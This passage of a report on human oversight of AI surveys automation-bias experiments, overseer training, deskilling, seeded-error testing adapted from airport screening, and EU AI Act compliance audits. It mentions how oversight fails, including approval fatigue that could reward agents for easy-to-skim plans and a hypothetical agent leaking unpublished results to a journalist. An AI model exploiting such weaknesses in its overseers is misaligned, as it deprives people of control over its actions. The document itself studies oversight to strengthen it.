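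The lecture has made the official more suspicious but no better at recognising a wrong flag, while the practice has improved their judgment. An agency that counted only how many wrong flags the official cleared would think both courses worked equally well.

More suspicion may still be worthwhile. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one flag in ten is incorrect, the official's original threshold is about right when missing an incorrect flag does four times as much harm as clearing a correct one, and the threshold after the lecture is about right when it does ten times as much. The agency has to decide which ratio it believes before it can say whether the lecture helped.

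Suspicion also does more harm when errors are rare. If only one flag in 100 were wrong, the lecture would lead the official to clear two more wrong flags out of every 1,000 flags, but also about 143 more right ones.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors.

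Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Only half of their cases contained an error, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice the average drop.

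The researchers attributed the difference to automation bias, which is only partly justified. Every doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial could only compare bad advice with good advice, and some of the gap must reflect good advice that the first group never got. A simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals is clearer because it also measured their accuracy without help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

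The best-known older experiment is a 2023 study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

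| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped radiologists mainly when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced were 37 percentage points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with right ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, and 30% of them were wrong. A real tool with that error rate would probably not stay in use for long, so the experiment does not show how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

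Hiring and lending decisions are closer to the benefits official's work. In an experiment published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one programmed to be fair. They followed the discriminatory system about as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override the AI.

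The interviews suggest that this result may stem from people's intentions as well as poor judgment, and a course on how the AI works would not change those intentions. Discrimination is also hard to see in a single case. A recruiter who reads one rejected application may find the rejection reasonable. It is the oversight specialist's job to compare hundreds of applications, which is the only way to see that women fare worse than equally qualified men.

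Some experiments probably exaggerate how gullible overseers are. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave them problems they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When domain experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent. The mammography study is an exception, since its radiologists showed automation bias while doing familiar work.

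### Does training help?

The physician trial cannot show whether training helps, because every doctor in it had taken the 20-hour course. Untrained doctors might have done just as badly or far worse. The trial shows only that a fairly substantial course did not make doctors immune to AI errors.

A 2026 pilot, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gives a reason to doubt courses that mainly raise awareness. After being taught about AI and its limitations, 185 medical students worked through a case without AI and then with it. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26, and both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same. The students could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was an improvement. Awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for, would be of limited use to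 an overseer in that position. This study had no untrained group either.

Clinicians may have the same difficulty. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that participants diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when an AI tool suggested the right answer and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. They tended to be more confident with the tool than without it, whether or not it was right, but the increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

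Direct practice with errors looks more promising. Sterz and colleagues recommend it, and a small 2008 laboratory experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey offers some support. Twenty-four participants ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more of the available information before accepting its advice, though they still did not check everything. More checking gives people a chance to catch an error, but they may still fail to recognise it.

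Longer professional training seems to help more than short courses, judging by the mammography results. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, the odds of showing automation bias were about one eleventh as high among the more advanced residents. With so few participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the researchers want larger studies to confirm it.

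Military training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on an identification task. Automation bias, measured as how often people abandoned their own answer for incorrect AI advice, was 3.9% for the cadets and 9.0% for the public. The cadets were also reluctant to accept correct advice, but apparently not much more so than the public, which suggests they had better judgment and weren't merely more suspicious of the AI. West Point selects its cadets carefully, though, so the difference may have existed before they arrived.

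None of this evidence isolates the effect of a training course for overseers. A better trial would randomly assign working officials to a lecture, practice with feedback, or no training. It would then give them all the same mix of right and wrong flags, and record how often they caught the wrong ones and how often they rejected the right ones. An agency could run this trial in a few weeks, and would be wise to do so before making either course compulsory.

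### Skills that fade

Even good training may not last if the overseer stops doing the underlying work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The share of examinations without AI in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

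This was a comparison over time, not a randomised trial, so changes in workload or in the patients could explain some of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to the system pointing things out, and looked less carefully without it. Either explanation would affect patients in much the same way, but a habit may be easier for an employer to reverse than a lost skill.

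Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents make this problem worse. An agent carries out a task in many steps and may ask its user to approve some of them. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can review them.
2. Repeated requests for approval wear people down until they stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".
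3. Because the agent does the work, people get less practice and lose track of what is going on.
4. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version. Tired approvals would then reward agents for plans that are easy to skim.

They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". Each step is plausible, but some have stronger evidence than others. Older research on automation strongly supports the loss of attention, while much of the evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts. The researchers present the training loop as a potential problem.

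Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents differ from the search engines people have already adapted to, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. This is a good reason to expect adapting to agents to be harder, but it doesn't rule it out. They recommend that employers have overseers regularly do the task without AI, rotate them between duties, and get them to record their own view before they see the system's output. Regular unaided work is probably the best protection against lost skill, but it uses up some of the time that the employer bought the system to save, so managers will be tempted to drop it.

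In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that the overseer's job has to change. They describe the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves each reply, she might as well write them herself. If she looks only at monthly totals, she may learn too late that the agent has shared unpublished results with a journalist. They propose that she set rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask, then inspect its records and revise the rules. This requires a good manager's ability to anticipate trouble and give clear instructions, which is not measured by experiments in which people accept or reject one answer at a time.

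### When the system is better than its overseer

Most of these experiments assume that the researchers know the right answer and that a competent overseer could find it. Either assumption may be false when a system outperforms the experts who check it.

Suppose an AI system answers 100 difficult physics problems, and an expert physicist checks the answers against colleagues' solutions. If five of those solutions are wrong and the system got those problems right, the physicist will mark five right answers as wrong, and these will count as errors caught. An overseer who accepted the system's answers to those five problems would be more accurate but would appear to have carelessly missed five errors.

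Medicine may face a similar problem. Medical Economics describes an August 2026 essay which argues that where AI alone outperformed humans, adding a person to check its work significantly lowered performance. One cause the essay gives is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three quarters of studies on the subject find this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. So the people best able to catch AI errors may also be the most likely to reject correct outputs. But nearly all the essay's data come from written cases and simulated tasks, according to epocrates. A doctor seeing a real patient may learn things that written cases don't include.

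A person can still be competent to oversee a system that performs better than they do on average. They can often check an answer they could not have produced. A physicist, for example, can test whether a formula gives the known result in a simple case, or ask a second system to derive it by another method. An overseer may also have information the system lacks. If a claimant phoned last week to explain a large deposit, the benefits official knows something the fraud score does not reflect.

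Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to work. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. An overseer who is weaker than the system might manage handovers well but still do harm by overriding routine answers. This person's most important skill is knowing which cases justify stepping in. When the correct answer later becomes known, an employer can check this skill by comparing each override with the output it replaced. If the original outputs were right more often than the overrides, the overseer is making things worse.

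Some decisions have no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether an overseer in hiring would have to accept the provider's interpretation of fairness, and argues that it is difficult to show that automation bias has distorted a decision without a stable true outcome to compare it with. Langer and colleagues likewise accept that measuring how well people detect unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness. An employer should therefore set that standard before it judges its overseers.

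### The person or the working conditions?

Ben Green, the most influential critic of oversight rules, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people are mostly unable to do what those policies expect of them. Worse, he argued, having a human in the process makes a flawed system look legitimate and creates a false sense of security. He wanted agencies to have to show that a system is appropriate, and produce evidence that people can oversee it, before relying on human oversight.

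If Green is right, licensing overseers could make matters worse by making an impossible job look more respectable. Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, and that it is too early to dismiss oversight because few people have defined what would make it effective. They point to cases in which people did catch errors. For example, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied workers at an American child-welfare hotline, where a technical fault had caused the screening tool to display some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

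This is some of the most encouraging evidence for the benefits official, because the errors were real and the workers were doing their normal job. They also had information about each call beyond the score. The case shows that Green's pessimism should not extend to every system, but it is not a reason to reject his demand for evidence in advance.

Working conditions affect how many errors people correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. People with favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer errors, but it is much easier for an employer to reduce the effort of making corrections than to change its employees' attitudes.

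How well people catch errors also depends on how much time they have. In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran on overseeing an AI system that grades exams, participants had 20 minutes to check the marks for 82 student answers. Many tried to check every one, which would have left them about 15 seconds per answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They already knew the subject well enough to grade the answers themselves, so more expertise would hardly have helped. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer that the AI tended to get wrong, but for this they had to know its weaknesses.

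The screen is harder to design well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports tests with 122 questions on which the AI was unsure. One kind of AI help, top-2 assistance, raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right, but not significantly on those it had got wrong. Another method split each question into smaller parts that people answered without seeing the AI's answers. This seemed to reduce overreliance, but on questions the AI had got right, accuracy was 25.1 points lower than with top-2 assistance.

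Explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias either, and they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) adds that the way an AI system helps people can change how much evidence they want before deciding, even when their accuracy stays the same. Systems that offered evidence about possible answers left this threshold about where it was without AI. An employer that measured only accuracy would miss a new interface's effect on how readily its overseers object.

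Personal ability still matters. An official who does not know that seasonal workers have irregular incomes will miss the same wrong flags whether they have a minute or an hour per file. But an employer cannot solve the problem by hiring better people. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography study were about as expert as any employer could hope to recruit, and they were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. An official's competence also varies with working conditions. If the benefits official passes an assessment with ten minutes for each claim, that is weak evidence of how they will perform at 200 claims a day, when they have less than two and a half minutes for each.

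## Can a test predict who will oversee an AI system well?

Employers test overseers to predict how well they will do the job when nobody is examining them, but many tests can't predict this. The benefits official might score 95% on a quiz about the fraud tool and still clear the wrong flags, or pass an assessment on Tuesday and fail the same one on Thursday.

A valid test measures what its designers say it measures. Showing that an overseer test is valid requires evidence that its content matches the job, that its scores are repeatable, and that they predict later performance.

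A test's content matches the job when candidates get the same kinds of cases as at work, in similar proportions and with the same time for each. For the benefits official, this means realistic files, a pace of 200 a day, and both correct and incorrect flags, because signal detection analysis requires both. Experienced officials can judge the match by reading the test, so this evidence is easy to gather. But it is weak, because a test can look just like the job and still produce scores that depend mostly on luck.

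Repeatability, or reliability, has an exact definition, which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, apply to airport screeners. A person's score X is the sum of a true score T, which they would average over endless repetitions of the test, and a random error e:

**X = T + e**

**Reliability = variance of T ÷ variance of X**

Reliability runs from 0, where the differences between people's scores are all due to chance, to 1, where none of them are. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. A test used to make decisions about individuals, such as whether to send them for retraining, should reach at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

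The margin of error in one person's score also depends on reliability. The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability). If officials' catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the reliability is 0.7, the standard error is about 5.5 points. An official who scores 80% probably has a true catch rate between 69% and 91%, so a pass mark of 75% would be rather unreliable for officials with scores near 80%.

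Predictive validity takes longest to establish because the employer has to test people, wait, and compare their scores with their later work, as researchers did with hazard perception scores and crashes. If only those who pass start work, the employer never learns how the others would have done. If managers know the scores, their opinion of someone's later work may reflect the scores rather than the work. An agency could avoid both problems by letting everyone who takes a trial version of the test start work under supervision and keeping the scores sealed until the follow-up ends.

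### Quizzes, simulations and observed work

A knowledge quiz is quick to mark and the same for everyone. It can show whether the official knows that a score of 80 is a rank and not a probability, but not whether they will notice a wrong flag in the 150th file of the day. Quizzes are most useful for ruling out people who lack knowledge the job requires, such as how to stop the system.

A simulation built from old claims, like a pilot's simulator check, can test every candidate on the same rare errors. There is some evidence that short simulations predict performance in a comparable job. In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) gave American airport screeners 72 simulated X-ray images on a tablet. Those who did better were also faster and more accurate at the real checkpoint. The link was statistically significant,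 but that doesn't mean it was strong. When the researchers presented the work in 2017, they declared that two of the three co-owned a company that assesses screeners.

Some simulations measure aptitude instead of learned skill. The Swiss research centre CASRA offers an object-recognition test for people applying to be screeners, and reported that higher scorers detected more fictional threats on the job (CASRA, 2012). An aptitude test for AI overseers would remain useful after software updates, but someone would first have to find out which aptitude matters.

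Observing real work captures the actual workload and distractions. However, errors are rare, and two officials never get the same files.

European airports use all three methods for the people who operate X-ray machines. Since January 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) has required new operators to pass a theory test or panel interview, a practical test, and a standardised test of interpreting X-ray images. To recertify, they repeat the theory and image tests, and the authority decides whether they also take another practical test or have their performance at work evaluated. Any institute that certifies them for the authority must be independent of their employers and, with an exception for practical tests, of their instructors. Operators who do not recertify within a reasonable time, normally three months at most, lose the right to do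 the work. This is far more than Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires of a deployer.

### How many good candidates would a test reject?

Suppose 1,000 people apply to oversee AI systems and 100 of them are unfit, meaning they would do the job badly for whatever reason. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would fail 80 of the 100 unfit people. It would also fail 20% of the 900 fit people, or 180. Of the 260 people who failed, 69% would have done the job well.

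The test still achieves something. Among the 740 people who pass, 20 are unfit, or 2.7%, compared with 10% of the original applicants. The employer can also move the pass mark. If the scores of fit and unfit people follow two overlapping bell curves, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Pass mark | Sensitivity | Specificity | Unfit people who fail | Fit people who fail | Fit share of all who fail | Unfit people who pass |
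|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 95% | 50 | 45 | 47% | 50 |
| Middle | 80% | 80% | 80 | 180 | 69% | 20 |
| High | 95% | 52% | 95 | 432 | 82% | 5 |

The higher the pass mark, the more fit people the test rejects for each additional unfit person it keeps out. Going from the low to the middle mark keeps out 30 more unfit people and rejects 135 more fit ones, or 4.5 fit people for each unfit one. Going from the middle to the high mark keeps out another 15 unfit people and rejects another 252 fit ones, or about 17 for each. Rejecting that many fit people might be justified for a job at the controls of a reactor, where one bad operator could do enormous harm. It would be hard to justify for a job in which a colleague checks the first few hundred decisions.

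Many of the fit people who fail would pass a second test. If luck alone had made them fail, only 36 of the 180 would fail again, along with 64 of the 80 unfit people, and the share of fit people among those rejected would fall to 36%. But another 16 unfit people would pass. People also fail for reasons that don't change between attempts, such as unfamiliar jargon in the questions, and a retest would not help them.

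The results also depend on whom the employer tests. Suppose an agency gives the same test, with the middle pass mark, only to officials who have already missed several obvious errors, and half of these officials are unfit. Of every 1,000 tested, 400 unfit people and 100 fit people would fail, so only 20% of those who fail would be fit. Ontario's medical warnings already suggested testing people when there is a specific reason to doubt them, and this example strengthens that case.

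### Why ordinary work gives too few errors

An employer could skip the test and simply record how many of the AI system's errors each overseer catches at work. The difficulty is that a catch rate based on a handful of errors means very little. The number of errors needed for a 95% margin of ten percentage points either way is:

**n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ 0.1²**

Here p is the true catch rate. The employer doesn't know it in advance, so the cautious choice is 0.5, which gives the largest answer, about 96 errors.

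If the fraud tool makes one error per 1,000 cases and the official reviews 200 cases a day, an error will come up about once every five working days. Collecting 96 errors would take 480 working days, or about two years. A margin of five points would require 384 errors, which would take about eight years. Both estimates assume that someone eventually discovers every error, including those the official missed.

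If the system made one error per 100 cases, 48 working days would be enough to find out whether its overseer is good at the job. It takes longer with a more reliable system because there are fewer errors to catch.

### Seeded errors in airport screening

Employers can shorten the wait by planting known errors among the real cases. The idea predates airport security, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 passage by the psychologist Donald Broadbent on people who monitor radar or inspect factory goods.

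Airports call their version threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the picture again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. A message also appears when a screener misses a fictional threat, and the system records every hit and miss.

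At many European airports, screeners whose hit rate in these records is too low must retrain and pass an image test before they go back to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). In the United States, when Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed the system in *Aviation Security* (2016), managers at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had to check the results monthly and send low scorers for training. American screeners also had to pass an annual proficiency review to keep their jobs, with two or sometimes three attempts at each part.

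Buser and colleagues studied an airport that projected fake threats onto the X-ray images of 2.9% of bags. At that rate, the benefits official would get about six seeded errors a day and would reach 96 errors in 17 working days instead of 480 days.

### What the airport studies found

The data came from 728 screeners and almost 1.2 million fictional threats over four years. To estimate reliability, Buser and colleagues repeatedly split each screener's results into two random halves and measured how well the halves agreed. On average, a screener had to see 125 fictional threats for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9.

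A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, described this pattern well. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability:

**r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]**

For example, 481 threats are 3.85 times as many as 125, so the formula gives a reliability of 3.85 × 0.7 ÷ (1 + 2.85 × 0.7) = 0.9. By the same formula, a test with 50 seeded errors would have a reliability of only about 0.48 if overseers' scores behaved like the screeners'. An agency could use such a test to find training needs, but should not dismiss anyone because of the result.

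A test's reliability depends on its difficulty as well as its length. Over the four years, the number of fictional threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 roughly doubled, from 93 to 189. Measurement error shrank, but so many screeners were now catching nearly everything that their scores hardly differed. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) found the same problem in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. The images shown to 333 cabin-baggage screeners were easy, and reliability never exceeded 0.58. With a harder set of images and at least six months of data, reliability passed 0.9 for 74 screeners of checked baggage. Easy seeded errors therefore show that overseers are paying attention, but do not separate good overseers from mediocre ones.

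To check validity, Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose hit rate on fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 85% rather than 79%.

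This is useful evidence that the seeded scores measure a real skill, but it doesn't quite show that they predict it. For each covert test, the researchers averaged the screener's scores from the six months before and the six months after, so some of the scores used as predictors came after the test. The researchers studied only one airport, and they note that earlier American research found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another. Much of the European evidence also comes from a small group of researchers around Adrian Schwaninger, who is affiliated with CASRA and co-wrote all the studies of fictional threats described here.

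Hit rates were higher for fictional threats than for the items in covert tests, so an overseer who catches 90% of seeded errors may catch a smaller share of real ones. Seeded errors are better for comparing people, or tracking one person over time, than for estimating how many real errors get through. If the law required overseers to catch at least 90% of seeded errors, an organization could easily meet the requirement by seeding obvious ones.

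Covert tests can also give wrong results. After an independent contractor ran tests, TSA concluded that the pass rates from one of its own covert-testing programmes were unreliable (GAO, 2016). A benefits agency that validates its exam against managers' file reviews should likewise check whether those managers catch the errors in the files.

### How seeding changes behaviour

People are less likely to notice something they rarely see. According to Riz à Porta and colleagues, this happens because screeners need more evidence before they raise the alarm when threats are rare. Airports use seeding partly to make threats more common and so keep screeners alert. But a catch rate measured this way applies to a job in which errors are fairly common. If the fraud tool made one real error per 1,000 cases and the agency seeded 2.9%, the official would meet 29 seeded errors for every real one.

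This is acceptable if the seeding never stops, because the extra alertness is then part of the normal job. An agency that seeded errors only during an annual exam week would learn only how officials behave that week. With continuous seeding, however, the official would spend about 3% of the working day on invented cases and might also clear more flags that were correct.

False alarms are easy to overlook. The cabin-baggage system that Buser and colleagues studied recorded hits and misses but gave no usable count of false alarms. Hofer and Schwaninger found that individual cabin-baggage screeners raised the alarm on between 0% and 19% of bags without a fictional threat. Some of these bags contained real prohibited items, but differences this large suggest that some high hit rates partly reflect a greater readiness to raise the alarm. For checked baggage, the airport could also project images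 of harmless bags, which gave a proper false-alarm rate. The benefits agency could do the same by adding old claims that were correctly flagged to the day's work.

Immediate feedback can also mislead the people being tested. A screener who presses the button and learns that no fictional threat was present may conclude that the bag is safe, even though what the screener spotted could be a real threat. Buser and colleagues give this risk as one reason to keep running covert tests. Similarly, an official who cleared a flag and then saw the message "not a test" might begin to doubt a correct decision. An agency could delay the feedback until the end of the week.

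Seeded cases must also look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images with fictional threats. After weighting the results, they estimated that 34% of such images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The estimate was 65% for images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those with the threat in a bag. Screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. Benefits officials could similarly learn to recognize invented claimants if their files were all unusually tidy.

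People can also score well without skill by recognising test items they have seen before. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, yet scores still rose, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. For some systems that project whole bags, the EU's 2015 aviation security rules require an image library large enough that a screener should not see the same image twice within 12 months.

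If the agency attached a false score to a real claimant's file and the official missed it, the claimant could lose a payment, a danger that baggage screening mostly avoids. The agency would have to use closed or invented files and make sure that no decision on them took effect.

### How long does a result stay true?

Under the same 2015 rules, X-ray operators recertify at least every three years. Guns and knives look much the same from one year to the next, so a three-year-old test result still has some predictive value. AI systems can change much faster, so an overseer's result may become outdated sooner.

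If the provider replaced the model behind the fraud-scoring tool every two weeks, the agency wouldn't have time to measure how well the official oversees any one version, because the official would need more than three weeks to encounter 96 seeded errors from that version. However, a deployer doesn't have to adopt each new model, and a fraud-scoring tool may stay the same for a year.

After an update, the official's knowledge of benefits law and ability to read a file still apply, but their knowledge of where the tool goes wrong may not. A certificate could therefore have a general part that lasts for years and a part tied to a version of the system, much as a type rating qualifies a pilot for a particular type of aircraft.

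To decide whether the second part has expired, the agency could run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 past claims. Suppose the old version wrongly flags 40 and the new one wrongly flags 30. The new version is more accurate, but if it shares only 10 of its mistakes with the old one, the official may never have practised on anything like the other 20. The agency should check what those 20 have in common. A retest would add little if they resemble mistakes the official already knows, but if most involve, say, people who have recently moved house, the agency should write new test cases about such claims.

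The official also needs to know which weaknesses the provider has fixed. Someone who has learned to distrust flags on irregular wages will keep clearing them after they have become reliable, and will now be wrong more often than the tool. A test would reveal this only if it included the new version's correct flags, not just its errors.

Staff who are told about an update may still not know how to apply it. Officials at nine American airports told GAO that screeners learned some procedure changes from "read and sign" binders, in which they signed a statement that they had read the change. Screeners reported that this did not ensure they understood how to apply it at the checkpoint. Officials at two airports described a procedure that changed while new recruits were halfway through their introductory course, so instructors had to teach the new steps separately afterwards.

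### Checklists or experiments?

A regulator checking whether a deployer's oversight works faces the same choice between evidence that is easy to gather and evidence that is convincing. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe this choice for Article 14 of the AI Act.

One option is for an auditor to use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has received adequate training and been made aware of automation bias, and that there is a stop button. Companies and auditors already know how to do this. But a deployer can meet every requirement on the list while its overseers miss most of the errors. The list could also grow without end, because auditors could add items at any level of detail on matters such as the overseer's skills and the length of shifts.

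Researchers could instead test oversight directly, by having overseers monitor the system for a set period and recording whether they detected bad outputs, stepped in when necessary and overrode the system correctly. An experiment could also compare two screen designs or two ways of organising the work. Such tests provide evidence of whether oversight works, but they need specialists in research on human behaviour, and a result from a bank may not apply to a hospital. Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often a deployer should repeat them, for example after an update or a change of staff.

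The law's vagueness complicates both options. An auditor has no agreed measure of whether someone "understands" a system's limitations, and competing definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. Langer, Lazar and Baum expect that, because of this uncertainty, small businesses without a compliance department may hesitate to use AI at all, while other companies could defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible.

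They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. But bad oversight can produce very clear checklist results. The hiring manager in the British regulator's case study, who had training and full authority but only glanced at the candidates marked red, would easily have passed the checklist. It would be better to choose which deployers to test by how much harm their systems could do, and to add some at random.

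Seeded errors could also make direct testing much cheaper than Langer, Lazar and Baum assume, because officials would be tested during their normal work. An auditor's checklist could then cover results instead of training: how many seeded errors the official faced in the past six months, how many they caught, how many correct flags they cleared by mistake, and which version of the tool was in use. A small business with one overseer and a few cases a week could not produce such figures, so it would need a shared simulation or a simpler rule. Seeding would also do little to test for fairness, where people may disagree about which cases are errors.

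### Certificates for AI overseers

It is unclear whether anyone has published evidence that holders of any certificate for AI overseers catch more errors at work. In 2026, Gaube and colleagues still listed who is qualified to oversee AI as a question that needs an answer, and described the criteria for compliance as hard to turn into measurements. A certificate issued before anyone has settled these points may still show that its holder has learned something useful.

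An organisation can have a long-established testing system and still lack evidence that its training improves results. GAO describes four levels at which an organisation can evaluate training: whether trainees liked it, what they learned, whether they work differently afterwards, and whether the organisation performs better. TSA, which tested its screeners every year, had evaluated only a few leadership courses at the third level and none at the fourth.

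An employer considering a certificate should ask the issuer how many certificate holders it tracked on the job, how it found the errors they missed, and how people without the certificate did on the same cases. If the issuer has data only on exam pass rates and trainee satisfaction, the employer should treat the certificate as proof of study and test its overseers on its own system.

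## When do fitness standards exclude disabled people without good reason?

Nearly all the remote assistants at Motional, one of the self-driving car companies that answered Senator Markey, hold an American driving licence. The few who don't could not get one because of a physical disability. They can still do the job, which is to advise the cars and involves no driving, but a rule that every assistant must hold a licence would exclude them. California requires every remote assistant to hold a valid licence, so its rules would probably exclude them if Motional tested its cars there.

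The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considered Motional's exceptions very different from Waymo's use of foreign licences. The assistants covered by Motional's exceptions could take a theory test, like Waymo's overseas staff, to show they know American traffic rules. Most medical standards for a licence concern controlling a car.

A fitness standard excludes disabled people without good reason if the job does not require the capacity the standard measures, or if a disabled person could do the job with different equipment or duties. Courts have had to decide who must prove this and how much proof to require.

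### Three judgments of the EU's Court of Justice

Wolfgang Glatzel lost his driving licence for drink-driving in April 2010. When he applied for a new one, the Bavarian authorities let him drive cars and motorcycles again, but not lorries over 3.5 tonnes. He had perfect sight in his left eye and with both eyes open, but since birth he had been able to make out only hand movements with his right eye alone. EU law requires lorry drivers to have a visual acuity of at least 0.1 in the worse eye, with no exceptions.

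A Bavarian appeal court commissioned expert reports and concluded that Glatzel should get his licence, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Wolfgang Glatzel contre Freistaat Bayern* (2014). People who lose their depth perception adapt within six months at most, without practice, and Glatzel had had his whole life to adapt. The 0.1 minimum therefore had to serve another purpose, which was to ensure that a driver whose good eye suddenly failed could see well enough with the other to pull over. The Bavarian judges thought that Glatzel's peripheral vision would be enough for this, and that such a sudden loss was extremely rare.

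The Court of Justice still upheld the minimum. It reviews complex medical judgments by EU legislators only for obvious error or abuse of their powers. In 2005 an expert working group had admitted that research was scarce and found the previous minimum of 0.5 unjustified. But it wanted lorry drivers to have a "spare eye" because of their greater responsibility, and on its advice legislators lowered the minimum to 0.1. The Court held that legislators could put road safety first while the science was uncertain.

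The Bavarian court had also objected that car drivers who miss the eyesight standard can still qualify in exceptional cases, after a medical examination and a practical test. The Court of Justice replied that car and lorry drivers are not comparable, because lorries are bigger and handle differently.

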